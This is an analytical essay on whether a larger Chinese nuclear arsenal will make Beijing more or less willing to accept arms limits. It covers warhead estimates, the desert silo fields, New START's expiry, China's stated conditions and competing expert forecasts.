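# Will a larger nuclear arsenal make China more willing to accept arms limits?

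## What China has built and what it says about limits

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and kept a small force for the next half-century. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads, began negotiating ceilings on them in 1969 and later dismantled most of them. China stayed out of those negotiations and has never accepted binding numerical limits on its nuclear weapons. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), its standing reason is that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. China has been closing that gap since about 2020, and nobody outside Beijing knows whether it will keep refusing limits as the gap shrinks.

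The last treaty that capped the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. US President Donald Trump wants the United States, Russia and China to agree on reductions, but when he met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they announced only a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) notes that some Americans want to put more warheads on existing missiles in response to China's new deployments. Whether that is wise depends partly on how a larger arsenal will affect China's willingness to accept limits. Washington can wait if growth will make China more willing, but if it will make China less willing,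 each year of waiting raises the level at which any future ceiling could be set.

A similar question comes up in artificial intelligence, where China has less computing power than the United States and would be asked to accept a limit on it.

### How large the three arsenals are

News reports use three different counts of nuclear warheads, often without saying which. Deployed warheads sit on missiles or at bomber bases, ready for use. The stockpile is every warhead assigned to a country's military, whether deployed or in storage. Total inventory adds retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Mixing these counts when comparing countries can easily produce a ratio that is wrong by a large factor. The Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces, 2026* (2026) includes a guide to the categories.

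The warhead figures in the table are the most recent independent estimates, for January 2026, from *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). The last column shows land-based launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which have a range above 5,500 km. The Chinese figure in that column comes from *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

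| | Deployed warheads | Stored warheads | Stockpile | Retired warheads | Total inventory | ICBM launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 | 400 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 | 324 |
| China | about 34 | 586 | 620 | none known | 620 | 475 |

The United States has about six times as many warheads as China in its stockpile, and about eight times as many if retired warheads are included, since China has no known backlog of these. It has more than fifty times as many deployed warheads, because China stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles. China already has more ICBM launchers than either the United States or Russia, although Kristensen and colleagues estimate that only some 300 of its 475 launchers may have missiles assigned to them.

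These columns are easy to confuse. Breaking Defense (2025) compared a possible future Chinese stockpile of 1,500 with the total American and Russian inventories and called it "only a third". Kristensen and colleagues compared the same 1,500 with the US stockpile and called it "less than half". The gap looks wider in the news story mainly because the total inventories include more than a thousand scrapped weapons on each side. In the politics of arms limits, the stockpile is usually the fairest single measure because it covers every weapon a military could use after some preparation.

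Estimates of China's arsenal are uncertain because China has never published its size. SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists both put it at 620 warheads, but their agreement adds little because Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda work on both counts. The other main source is the US Defense Department, whose December 2025 report put the stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024. Kristensen and colleagues cannot reproduce the Pentagon's number from visible forces unless they assign up to 160 warheads to new missile silos, and no public evidence shows warheads there. The independent estimate therefore depends to some extent on the official American one. The figure of 34 deployed warheads is even less certain because it is based in part on what US officials have told the researchers in private.

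### The growth since 2015 and the silo fields

China's nuclear arsenal has clearly grown. SIPRI estimates that it rose from about 260 warheads in 2015 to about 600 in January 2025, with most of the increase coming late in that period. Breaking Defense reported that SIPRI's count rose from about 500 to over 600 in the year to January 2025. The Pentagon estimates that the stockpile roughly tripled between 2020 and 2024, from a lower starting point than SIPRI's. Growth then slowed to about 20 warheads in 2025, by SIPRI's estimate.

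New missile silos in the desert, though, changed foreign opinion. A silo is a hardened underground launcher for one missile. In 2021 independent analysts using commercial satellite images, among them Jeffrey Lewis, Decker Eveleth, Korda and Kristensen, published the locations of three large silo fields under construction in northern China. Kristensen and colleagues date the start of construction to March 2020 and count 120 silos at Yumen in Gansu province, 110 at Hami in Xinjiang and 90 at Yulin, west of the city of Ordos. All 320 are for solid-fuel missiles, which crews can launch quickly because they need no fuelling first. China is also building 30 silos for older liquid-fuel missiles in mountains further south and east.

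The Yumen field alone covers about 1,110 square kilometres, with silos roughly three kilometres apart in an almost perfect triangular grid. All three fields lie deeper inland than nearly all of China's other known ICBM bases, out of range of American conventional cruise missiles. It is still unclear how many of the silos hold missiles and how many China means to fill.

Chinese officials have complained of "exaggerated" American claims. They have not denied building the fields, but they have barely acknowledged them. The largest change in China's nuclear force in decades therefore came without an official explanation of what it is for or how far it will go.

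### What "catching up" could mean

Parity, or rough equality of nuclear forces, means little unless one specifies which forces and which countries are being compared. China has more ICBM launchers than the United States, but its warhead stockpile is far smaller. SIPRI points out that even 1,000 Chinese warheads would be about a quarter of either the American or the Russian stockpile. China has barely begun to close the gap in deployed warheads. Trump said after Shenzhen that China could catch up with the United States within a decade, according to Qatar Day's *Trump Says China Expanding Nuclear Arsenal at Rapid Pace* (2026). Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that the present expansion will end in parity with the US arsenal.

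Some American officers say that totals are the wrong measure. Thomas Bussiere, then deputy commander of the US command in charge of nuclear forces, argued in 2021 that the posture and readiness of fielded weapons count as well as the stockpile. He has a point, but that standard is so loose that almost any force could qualify as a "peer", and it gives negotiators no specific limit to write into a treaty.

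A country can also have enough weapons without having as many as its rival. Secure retaliation, or second-strike capability, is the ability to strike back with devastating effect after absorbing a first strike. The number of warheads that would land in retaliation is roughly the number in the arsenal, multiplied by the share that would survive an attack, then by the share of survivors that would get past missile defences. If a country has 200 warheads, a tenth survive and half of those get through, 10 land. Tripling the arsenal raises that to 30. Keeping 200 warheads but raising the surviving share to a half, by hiding launchers or moving them about, raises it to 50. These numbers are invented, and real planners face much messier ones, but they show why a government worried about American missile defences or precise conventional weapons might want more warheads without caring about equality,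 or might instead spend on tunnels, submarines and mobile launchers.

China may have been reasonably well placed on this measure even before it built the silos. Kristensen and colleagues judge that even a large nuclear adversary could not stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles, because China's launchers are dispersed in tunnels across vast mountain areas. That may or may not be enough for Chinese leaders. Two countries are mutually vulnerable when neither can prevent the other from retaliating. Cold War arms control rested on this condition, though many people find it repellent. A side that knows it can always answer an attack loses less by accepting a limit on its weapons.

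A country can also protect its nuclear force by adopting launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors detect an incoming attack, before anything lands. The Pentagon believes that China is moving toward this posture. It makes missiles harder to destroy in their silos, but it means relying on radar and satellite data for a decision that cannot be reversed.

China also pledges never to be the first to use nuclear weapons in any circumstances, a policy known as no first use. Launch on warning does not strictly break the pledge if the sensors are right, since the other side has already fired. Outsiders disagree about how firm the pledge is. Chinese officials have said privately in the past that they reserve the right to use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons struck their nuclear forces, and the Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first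 if a defeat over Taiwan threatened the regime. Kristensen and colleagues see little evidence that the Chinese government has abandoned the policy.

### Limits, risk reduction and the end of New START

Governments often announce "arms control" when they have agreed only to risk reduction, which makes accidental or mistaken war less likely without capping anyone's forces. It usually involves measures such as hotlines and advance notice of missile launches. China already has a launch-notification agreement with Russia, and in September 2024 it notified the United States, France and other countries before firing an ICBM into the Pacific. Limits are much more demanding because they restrict how many weapons a government may own. A freeze is a limit that holds each side at its present level and so preserves any gap between them. A freeze on stockpiles today would fix the United States at 3,700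 warheads and China at 620, so Beijing would understandably be reluctant to sign.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, is the most recent example of real limits. It held each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (strategic weapons are the long-range ones meant for the other country's homeland) and also capped the missiles and bombers that carry them. It did not limit warheads in storage or shorter-range weapons, of which Russia has about 1,800. Kristensen and Korda count 1,770 deployed American warheads, more than the treaty's cap, because they include roughly 300 weapons at American bomber bases and 100 or so shorter-range bombs in Europe, whereas the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. The other 1,370 or so in their count are on missiles.

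The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Russia had offered in September 2025 to keep to the central limits informally for another year, but it had received no official American reply by December, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025). None of the three arsenals is now capped, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*. The official data exchanges between Russia and the United States have also ended.

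Now that the system of limits is gone, China cannot easily be the exception to it. But China says it will join talks only if the two largest nuclear powers reduce their arsenals first, and they are now free to expand them.

### What Beijing says it would accept

Fu Cong, who headed the arms control department of the Chinese foreign ministry, stated that condition in July 2020, when the first Trump administration was pressing China to join its talks with Russia. He told reporters in Beijing that if the United States was ready to come down to the Chinese level, "China would be happy to participate the ...", but added, "we know that's not going to happen." The Washington Times (2020) reported both remarks and Fu's charge that the American pressure was a "ploy to divert attention" from the need to extend New START.

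Washington treated Fu's words as an opening. Morgan Ortagus, the State Department's spokeswoman, welcomed what she called a Chinese commitment to negotiate and announced an invitation to Vienna. That reading was generous, because Fu had set a condition that he expected nobody to meet. His words are weak evidence that China wanted a deal, but better evidence that it considers equal numbers, reached by American cuts, a fair starting point.

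As China adds warheads, the American cut it demands gets smaller. In 2020 the Pentagon put the Chinese stockpile in the low 200s, so an American stockpile of about today's size would have had to shrink by more than nine-tenths to match it. Matching 620 Chinese warheads would take a cut of about five-sixths, which is still unthinkable in Washington.

The fullest official statement came five years later, on 27 November 2025, when China's State Council Information Office published the white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. The Arms Control Association called it the most definitive white paper on nuclear policy in some 20 years. The office wrote that the countries with the largest arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities" for disarmament and should make "drastic and substantive reductions" that are verifiable, irreversible and legally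 binding. It said the process should move towards a "downward balance", and that all nuclear-weapon states, which would include Britain and France, should join multilateral negotiations "when conditions are ripe". It did not list those conditions or give a number that would satisfy it.

The government said it keeps its nuclear forces at the "minimum level required for national security" and "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race", whether in spending, quantity or scale. It also listed what China is improving: early warning, command and control, the ability to get missiles past defences, rapid response and survivability. These improvements fit a search for secure retaliation quite well. The government's position also leaves room for a much larger force. It has treated stockpiles of both 260 and 620 warheads as the minimum, and Kristensen and colleagues observe that China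 has never defined how large a "minimum" is or what would count as an arms race.

The office expressed reservations about risk reduction, even though its government had just agreed to a dialogue on it. It wrote that no measures suit every nuclear power because their forces and policies differ so much, and it attacked the "hypocritical approach" of provoking crises while calling for lower risks. It proposed a treaty on mutual no first use, which China first drafted in 1994. It also held that transparency about intentions and policies has the most practical value at present, so American negotiators, who tend to want numbers, would get few.

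The Arms Control Association says Beijing has relied on the formula about special responsibility to avoid serious arms control discussions. That fairly describes the formula's effect, but Beijing may also believe in the principle.

The two halves of the official case are also somewhat at odds. If, as it says, China sizes its force purely by its own security needs, the American total should not matter much to whether it accepts a ceiling. Yet the reason it gives for staying out of talks is the gap between the two countries' totals, which suggests that it will negotiate when the numbers are closer.

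Fu's offer and the white paper both describe the gap between the arsenals closing through American and Russian cuts. Beijing has promised nothing about what it would do if it closed the gap by building more weapons, and most of the disagreement among analysts stems from that omission. China has not said how large its arsenal would have to be for it to join the countries with the "largest nuclear arsenals" and take on their responsibilities, though it already has the third largest stockpile in the world. It could therefore reach near-equality and still decline to negotiate without contradicting its past statements.

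Some expect China to accept limits once it has caught up, because a treaty would then no longer hold it in an inferior position. Others expect a larger arsenal to make China less willing, because a ceiling would take away advantages it had gained. A third view is that the size of the arsenal matters less than China's confidence in its ability to retaliate and its relations with the United States.

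## The case that China will accept limits once it has caught up

People who expect China to accept limits once it has caught up mostly start by arguing that a freeze would legally bind it to today's gap in warheads. This explains quite well why Beijing refuses now, but it is less clear that we can use it to predict what Beijing will do later.

### The freeze argument

A freeze today would hold the United States at 3,700 warheads and China at 620, fixing the American advantage at roughly 6 to 1 for as long as the treaty lasted. China would also give up more growth, since its stockpile has been growing faster than any other country's.

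Equal percentage cuts would not solve this. If both countries halved their stockpiles, the United States would have 1,850 warheads and China 310, and the ratio would stay the same. China would also have less to retaliate with. If a tenth of its warheads survived an attack and half of those got through, 620 would put 31 on target and 310 about 15. (The same invented rates would leave the United States with about 92 after halving its stockpile, which is still a great many.)

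An equal ceiling would end China's inferiority, but today it would be a very bad deal for Washington. With a ceiling of 1,500 warheads each, the United States would have to remove 2,200 from its stockpile, while China would remove none and could add 880. After the Shenzhen summit, Donald Trump said it was hard for anyone to say, "We have 4,000 nuclear weapons, we'll give up half," according to Reuters' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*. Even that cut would leave the United States with 2,000, above the 1,500 ceiling.

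A ceiling of 1,500 warheads would become a better bargain for Washington as China's arsenal grows. With 1,000 warheads, China could still add 500 under the ceiling, but with 1,500 it could add none. In return for removing 2,200 of its own warheads, the United States would then prevent China from going on to 2,000 or 3,000. China can offer little restraint in exchange now, because it could not exceed 1,500 soon even without a ceiling.

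In *What's in it for China?* (2019), George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, recounted hearing an early version of this trade from an unnamed nuclear expert in Beijing. American intelligence had predicted that China would at least double its stockpile within a decade, which the expert took to mean about 600 warheads. He suggested that China join the talks and ask the United States and Russia to come down to 600. In return, China would promise not to build up to that number. Perkovich replied that neither Washington nor Moscow would seriously consider it. The expert laughed and asked what the Americans meant to offer instead, and Perkovich had no answer.

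China has since built the warheads that the expert proposed to forgo. Believers in the catch-up forecast would say that his offer achieved nothing in 2019 because it came too early. But he thought Chinese leaders would stay away from talks because they feared that one concession would lead to further American demands, and he did not say that China would sign once it had more weapons. More warheads might ease that fear, but would not obviously remove it.

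### What else a larger force might change

A small nuclear force survives partly because an attacker does not know where it is. In *China and Nuclear Arms Control*, Savelyev (2020), a researcher at the Primakov Institute in Moscow, explained why this makes treaties dangerous for China. Savelyev pointed out that recent treaties between the United States and Russia not only limited numbers but also required each side to give the other the coordinates of its ICBM silos, report changes to its forces and admit inspectors. Under a similar treaty, China would have to open its tunnels and stop concealing its mobile missiles. An enemy with many more warheads could then assign several to each known target and still have plenty left. Savelyev concluded that disclosure alone could destroy China's ability to retaliate, even if the treaty did not require it to scrap any weapons.

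The danger shrinks as the number of targets grows. An attacker aiming two warheads at each launcher would have needed about 200 for the hundred or so land-based launchers that Perkovich's contact counted in 2019. It would need 950 for China's present 475 ICBM launchers, or about 70 per cent of all the warheads on American missiles. China would also lose little by disclosing the positions of its desert silos, because analysts have already published them. This reasoning applies less to mobile missiles and submarines, which depend on hiding no matter how many there are.

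Savelyev also listed what China would have to do to keep its deterrent credible under an intrusive treaty. It would need many more weapons, a network of warning satellites and radars, and perhaps a policy of launch on warning, with warheads mounted on missiles in peacetime. He gave these as reasons for China to stay out. China has since started on several of them without a treaty, so joining one would now require fewer changes. But it still stores nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, and Savelyev had American and Russian cuts in mind when he said that China would need comparable forces before it could negotiate. His work therefore supports the forecast only indirectly.

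Tong Zhao, a Carnegie specialist formerly based in Beijing, argued in *Opportunities for Nuclear Arms Control Engagement With China* (2020) that China's interests would align with arms control over time because nobody gains from a wholly uncontrolled arms race. He wrote before anyone outside China had reported the new silo fields, and he saw no chance of a change within the following year. His best example was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. China was not a party and built such missiles freely. Russia complained that it was bound while China was not, then deployed a missile that the United States considered a violation, and the United States withdrew in 2019. American missiles of this kind could now appear in Asia. Zhao argued that China had contributed to this outcome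 by standing aside and was worse off for it.

The example is persuasive but limited. Zhao tied China's growing interest in arms control to its power and influence in general, and he did not recommend building more warheads first. When Hu Xijin, editor of the nationalist Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, called for 1,000 warheads, Zhao warned that this would damage China's image and might bring "more fear than respect", as Ramesh Thakur reported in *The Japan Times* in 2020.

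One argument is that China would value a treaty that recognised its status as an equal. Alexey Arbatov, who heads the Center for International Security at the Primakov Institute, made this argument in *Engaging China in Nuclear Arms Control* (2014), when most Western estimates put the Chinese arsenal at about 250 warheads. He wrote that China would not sign a treaty that enshrined American numerical superiority but might sign one with equal ceilings. Such a treaty, he argued, would mark China as the world's second superpower and give it Moscow's former place as Washington's main negotiating partner.

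Other specialists doubt that prestige matters so much. Savelyev thought it a mistake to expect China to negotiate in return for recognition as a great power, given what it would have to disclose. Michael Wheeler, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US government, wrote in *Nuclear Parity with China?* (2012) that parity was not a matter of honour for China and that its leaders had never made it a goal. Concern for status probably helps to explain what kind of treaty China would refuse, but it is weaker evidence that China would want one at all.

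### Who holds this view, and how firmly

Michael Clarke, a scholar at two Australian universities, comes closest to stating the forecast outright. Clarke (2025) discussed China's November 2025 white paper and raised "one possibility", that China may consider arms control with the United States only once it has reached at least parity. He thought the white paper showed more interest in equalising deterrence with the United States than in arms control. He also pointed to China's buildup and to the diplomatic habits it formed as the weaker party in its nuclear relationships.

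If Clarke is right, China will not engage seriously before parity, but it might still refuse to afterwards. "At least parity" could also mean that China wants more than equality, and Clarke noted that estimates differ about when the arsenals will match in quantity or quality. His essay therefore supports the claim that China will refuse limits now better than the claim that it will accept them later.

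Robert Rust, a China analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, is more hopeful, though chiefly about risk reduction rather than limits. In *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* (2025), he responded to fears that the chance for talks was closing by suggesting that it "might actually be opening". He warned that a dramatic breakthrough was probably not close, and thought it unlikely that China would ever have 1,550 warheads, let alone deploy that many. If he is right about the warheads, a treaty with New START's old ceiling would never constrain China, and the trade described above would have to take place at a much lower number.

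Rust and Clarke both draw on Wu Riqiang, a Chinese arms control scholar. According to Rust, Wu argues that China's weakness led it to put secrecy and the survival of its forces ahead of reassuring other countries. Wu expects the expansion to force a new approach that accepts the importance of risk reduction, and he thinks confidence in a more resilient arsenal may make China more willing to reassure others. But he is predicting more interest in preventing accidents, which is different from accepting limits on weapons. His reasoning also depends on whether the force can survive an attack, which China could achieve well short of equality.

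Arbatov attached demanding conditions to his forecast. He wrote that before China would agree to limits, the United States would have to stop expanding its missile defences in Asia and the Pacific. It would also have to limit its long-range conventional weapons, which China fears could destroy its nuclear missiles without nuclear warheads. Neither condition depends on the size of the Chinese stockpile. China might ease part of its worry by building more warheads, since more would get through US defences, but it would then have less need for US concessions and for the treaty.

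Wheeler was the most ambivalent. He thought that formal numerical parity might well be needed to bring China into arms control, but he doubted that China would want it. He imagined Chinese leaders finding that the United States and Russia had cut their arsenals to roughly China's level while nothing else in world politics had changed. He used Lora Saalman's survey of Chinese strategic writing and her interviews with Chinese experts to list what those leaders might say to each other. They might suspect that inspections were a way to find the weak points in their force. They might also recall that Washington had withdrawn from the treaty limiting missile defences when it suited, and conclude that American promises do not last.

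They might also say that strong countries use arms control to manage weak ones, and that China should wait until its "comprehensive power", which includes its economy and political influence, has grown. On this view, matching the American stockpile would not be enough, and China would have to feel equal in general. Wheeler presented these thoughts as informed speculation, and they are now 14 years old. He also expected China to go on expanding slowly, which now looks wrong. Still, his thought experiment addresses the right question, which is whether Beijing would sign if the condition it has set in public were met.

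Chinese officials have given some support to both answers. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, rejected talks in 2025, saying that Chinese and American nuclear forces were "not at the same level at all", according to TRT Global's *Beijing rejects Trump's call to include China in denuclearisation talks with Russia*. That objection would weaken as the two forces became closer in size. But Guo also said that the two countries' security environments and nuclear policies were totally different, and those differences could remain after the gap in numbers closed.

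### Which kind of limit becomes easier

The forecast is usually about "limits" in general, but different limits would affect China differently as its arsenal grows. The table shows the effects of several simple agreements on total stockpiles at different Chinese arsenal sizes, assuming the United States stays at 3,700 warheads.

| | China at 620 | China at 1,000 | China at 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
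| Equal ceiling of 1,500: warheads the US must remove | 2,200 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| Equal ceiling of 1,500: warheads China may still add | 880 | 500 | 0 |
| Equal ceiling at China's level: size of the US cut | 83% | 73% | 59% |
| Freeze: US warheads for each Chinese warhead | 6.0 | 3.7 | 2.5 |

Equal ceilings clearly become easier to agree on as China's arsenal grows, because China would avoid formal inferiority and the United States would need a smaller cut to reach China's level. Beijing would find a ceiling easiest to accept if it had already built everything it wanted, since a ceiling at that level would take away only the option of building more later. Washington would gain protection against further Chinese growth, which may be very valuable if it fears that growth, but China would not have to give up anything it currently wants.

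What a treaty counts matters nearly as much as the number it allows. New START limited deployed warheads, of which China has about 34. An equal ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would hardly constrain China even if its stockpile tripled, so long as it kept most of its warheads in storage. A ceiling on whole stockpiles would constrain it sooner, but inspectors would have to count warheads in bunkers, the kind of access China has most reason to fear. Beijing asks for comparable forces but has not said which count it means. Savelyev calculated in 2020 that bringing the United States and Russia down to China's level would mean cutting 65 to 75 per cent of their deployed long-range warheads, or at least 90 per cent of all their warheads.

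The obvious compromise between a freeze and equality is a fixed ratio, such as five American warheads for every two Chinese ones. China could get a better ratio as its arsenal grew, but an unequal treaty would not become much more acceptable to it. Any ratio other than one to one would put China's inferiority in writing, which Arbatov thought China would never sign. Once China had narrowed the gap to five to two, it would also have a better chance of closing it altogether, and so more reason to hold out for equality. Thakur saw no option between persuading China to accept significantly lower numbers and persuading the United States and Russia to permit parity.

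Arbatov proposed an equal ceiling of perhaps 400 to 500 on all land-based ballistic missiles with ranges above 500 km. In 2014 the United States had 420 to 450 such missiles, all of them ICBMs, and he estimated that China had about 480 of various ranges. Each could therefore have kept most or all of its force. The United States would have kept its large lead in submarines and bombers, and China would have been free to try to match it there. He noted that the first Soviet-American agreement on offensive weapons had also covered only some of them.

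Another attraction of capping launchers is that satellites can count silos, so such a treaty would need fewer inspectors than one covering stored warheads. The weakness is that one missile can carry several warheads, so a country with 400 launchers could have 400 warheads on them or 1,200.

China's growth has made Arbatov's formula harder to satisfy. The country now has 475 ICBM launchers, which would use up nearly the whole allowance even before its many shorter-range missiles are counted. A cap on ICBM launchers alone looks much more feasible. If only about 300 of those launchers have missiles assigned to them, as Kristensen and colleagues estimate, China could accept a cap of 400, keep all of those missiles and offer empty silos in exchange for concessions.

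By this one measure, China has already passed the United States, so if the forecast is right, it should now show some interest in a cap. There is little sign that it does. At Shenzhen, Beijing held to its demand that the United States and Russia cut first, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control On*. This counts only somewhat against the forecast, because China remains far behind in warheads and may not want to bargain over silos while it is still deciding how many to fill.

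### Whether three countries can be equal

The main objection to the forecast is that parity works between two countries but not among three. If the United States, Russia and China each had 1,550 warheads, each would face a combined 3,100 from the other two. This might not bother anyone in peacetime, but a government that expected its two rivals to fight together would consider itself outnumbered two to one.

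Suppose Russia and China each had 1,550 warheads, and the United States decided it had to match their combined total of 3,100. Russia would then face 4,650 American and Chinese warheads and, by the same rule, would want that many itself. China would then face 7,750 and want as many, and the United States would have to build more to match the new total.

This process has no stopping point. If the United States insists on an arsenal at least as large as Russia's and China's combined, and Russia insists on one at least as large as the American and Chinese arsenals combined, then the American arsenal must be at least as large as itself plus twice China's. That is possible only if China has no weapons. The result is the same if Russia insists only on matching the United States, so no treaty could satisfy both countries while China keeps any weapons.

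Wheeler quotes a 2011 report from the Royal United Services Institute, a defence research institute in London, which warned that several states might each insist on an arsenal equal to those of all their potential adversaries combined. The report's editors thought that the United States might want to be able to confront Russia and China together and would ask China to stay well below American and Russian levels, which China would probably reject as an "unequal treaty". They also found it hard to imagine Washington or Moscow agreeing to a common ceiling, because China could use it to justify building up to the permitted number.

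American politics has long favoured numerical equality with a single rival. After the first Soviet-American arms agreement in 1972 allowed the Soviet Union more missiles, Congress asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. Wheeler says this request effectively became a mandate. An equal ceiling for three countries would meet that requirement, but not the stricter one that the United States match Russia and China combined.

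Washington has been arguing about the stricter test since China's silos appeared. In October 2023 the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States, a bipartisan panel, concluded that the country would soon have to deter two nuclear peers at once for the first time. It recommended sizing American forces for the possibility that Russia and China would attack together, and preparing to load reserve warheads onto existing missiles, but it did not set a target equal to the other two arsenals combined. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States did not need to outnumber its competitors' combined total to deter them. A year later Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on Sullivan's staff, said that the country might still need more deployed weapons in the coming years.

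Much of this disagreement is about what American warheads are supposed to hit. If the aim is to destroy the other side's weapons before they can be fired, the number needed rises with the number of targets. Two warheads for each of China's 475 ICBM launchers and Russia's 324 would be about 1,600, more than New START allowed for all purposes. An American planner who thinks this way will consider an equal ceiling of 1,550 too low, and increasingly so as China digs more silos.

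If the aim is to be able to retaliate, the combined number of Russian and Chinese warheads matters much less. Additional warheads are dangerous only if they can destroy more of the American force that would retaliate. For example, if the United States had 1,550 deployed warheads and a joint attack destroyed two-thirds of them, about 500 would remain, enough to send 250 at each attacker. These figures are invented, but the result would be the same if Russia and China had twice as many warheads, provided they still could not reach the American submarines and other surviving forces.

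China's history is the best evidence for this reply. Thakur cites Zhao's observation that China protected itself throughout the Cold War against American and Soviet arsenals far larger than its own. The United States and Russia together still stockpile about 13 warheads for each Chinese one, and Beijing has never claimed that it needs to match them. Deterrence among three unequal powers has therefore been possible for decades, whatever the algebra implies about equality. China may have been lucky, or the other two may not have wanted to attack it very much, but it did not come close to the standard that some Americans now want the United States to meet.

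This reply shows that equal ceilings are not inherently unstable. It also weakens the case for the forecast, because a country whose small arsenal can deter two rivals with much larger ones does not need parity to be safe under a treaty. If China still waits for parity before it signs, its reasons will be status, bargaining power or mistrust. The United States would also have to be willing to offer equality when the time came, and the people who most fear a larger Chinese arsenal are the least likely to offer it.

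## The case that a larger arsenal will make China less willing

Many of those who most fear a larger Chinese arsenal expect Beijing to refuse limits whatever the arsenal's size. They think China's complaint about unequal numbers is an excuse, and that its leaders will find another once the numbers are closer. The Taipei Times (2021) argued in an editorial that China is unlikely to spend so much on weapons only to negotiate them away.

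A ceiling set at the level China had reached would take away only its option to build more, so the forecast that a larger arsenal will make China less willing to accept limits depends on why its leaders would want that option so badly. Some analysts think they want leverage over Taiwan, while others think they want respect or outright superiority. A separate argument is that Beijing gains more from talking about limits than it could from agreeing to them.

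### Leverage over Taiwan

China claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy that buys American weapons and hopes for American help if China attacks. Gerald Brown, a former State Department intelligence analyst now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CNN in October 2026 that the buildup "is deeply linked with political goals, namely its aggressive ambitions regarding Taiwan", according to Scripps News.

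If China invaded Taiwan, an American president would have to decide whether to fight a nuclear power over an island that matters more to Beijing than to Washington. The president might hope to make China back down by threatening nuclear escalation if China's arsenal were small and vulnerable, but that threat would be hard to believe if the arsenal were large. If China also had accurate nuclear weapons for use within the region, it could answer a limited American strike with a limited strike of its own. The president might then decide to stay out. On this view, a Chinese leader who accepted a limit on the arsenal would give up some of China's ability to deter American intervention.

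*China’s Nuclear Forces* (2021), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, says the scale of the buildup could mean China wants to shield conventional operations with nuclear weapons, and might even support a strategy of limited first use. The Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China’s Nuclear Modernization Program* is more cautious, treating a "nuclear shield" as only one possible purpose and seeing little evidence so far of a move to first use.

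In *Implications of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Modernization for the United States*, a Hudson Institute study partly funded by the Australian defence department, Lee and Lee (2025) argue that Xi Jinping wants the weapons mainly for their psychological effects. In their view, he wants rivals to lose the will to fight, and US allies such as Japan, South Korea and the Philippines to doubt that Washington would stand by them. They advise Washington to abandon "the false hope of arms control".

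Their evidence is weaker than their advice. They treat China's refusal of arms control as a sign that it always wanted more than a minimal deterrent, but China refused just as firmly when it had a couple of hundred warheads, and its fear of a freeze explains that refusal without any hidden ambition. They also note that Xi made the missile force a full military service in 2015, before the rivalry with Washington deepened under Donald Trump. Hui Zhang's *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026), which draws on Chinese-language sources, also dates the decision on the size of the new force to 2015–16. But Zhang finds that Beijing had come to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011, and worried chiefly about whether its weapons would survive an American attack. The timing therefore fits either a long-held ambition or a response to the American threat.

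Even if the buildup is mainly about Taiwan, China may not need parity in any type of weapon to gain leverage there. It would need enough ICBMs that would survive an attack to threaten American cities, and enough regional weapons to match a limited strike. In the Heritage Foundation's *Advantage Over Parity* (2024), Robert Peters and Andrew Harding say that China already has a nuclear advantage in the Western Pacific, and they put its whole arsenal at only a little over 500 warheads. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, also links the buildup to Taiwan but sees it as a defensive attempt to secure China's ability to retaliate, so that Washington cannot coerce it.

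If a few hundred warheads are enough to give China this leverage, an equal ceiling of 1,500 would preserve it and stop the United States from trying to overcome it by building more warheads. The Taiwan argument is a much better reason to expect China to resist limits on regional missiles than a ceiling on warheads. Alexey Arbatov's proposed cap on land-based missiles, for instance, would count many that China would rely on in a war over Taiwan.

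Lee and Lee could answer that fear has no threshold, and that each new silo field makes America's allies a little more nervous. Chinese leaders may also think the buildup is already working. According to *Amenințarea nucleară a Chinei și „catastrofa” ce planează asupra relației cu SUA*, a summary by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24 of an analysis in *Foreign Affairs*, Beijing believes a strong deterrent will make Washington treat it as an equal and stop challenging its core interests. The Trump administration's greater caution over Taiwan seems to support this belief. If Chinese leaders conclude that the buildup is working, they have little reason to stop. But Trump also wants trade deals with China, which might have made him cautious whatever the size of its arsenal.

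### Respect and the number 1,000

On 8 May 2020, Hu Xijin, then editor of *Global Times*, wrote in *China needs to increase its nuclear warheads to 1,000* (2020) that China should have 1,000 warheads "in a relatively short time" and at least 100 DF-41s, its most modern ICBMs. Tian noted in *China needs more nuclear warheads* (2020) that Trump was then repeating his call for China to join an arms control treaty. Hu wanted more warheads for their effect on American elites, arguing that nuclear weapons are in use every day because they shape how those elites treat China. He called Chinese experts who thought the arsenal large enough "as naïve as children".

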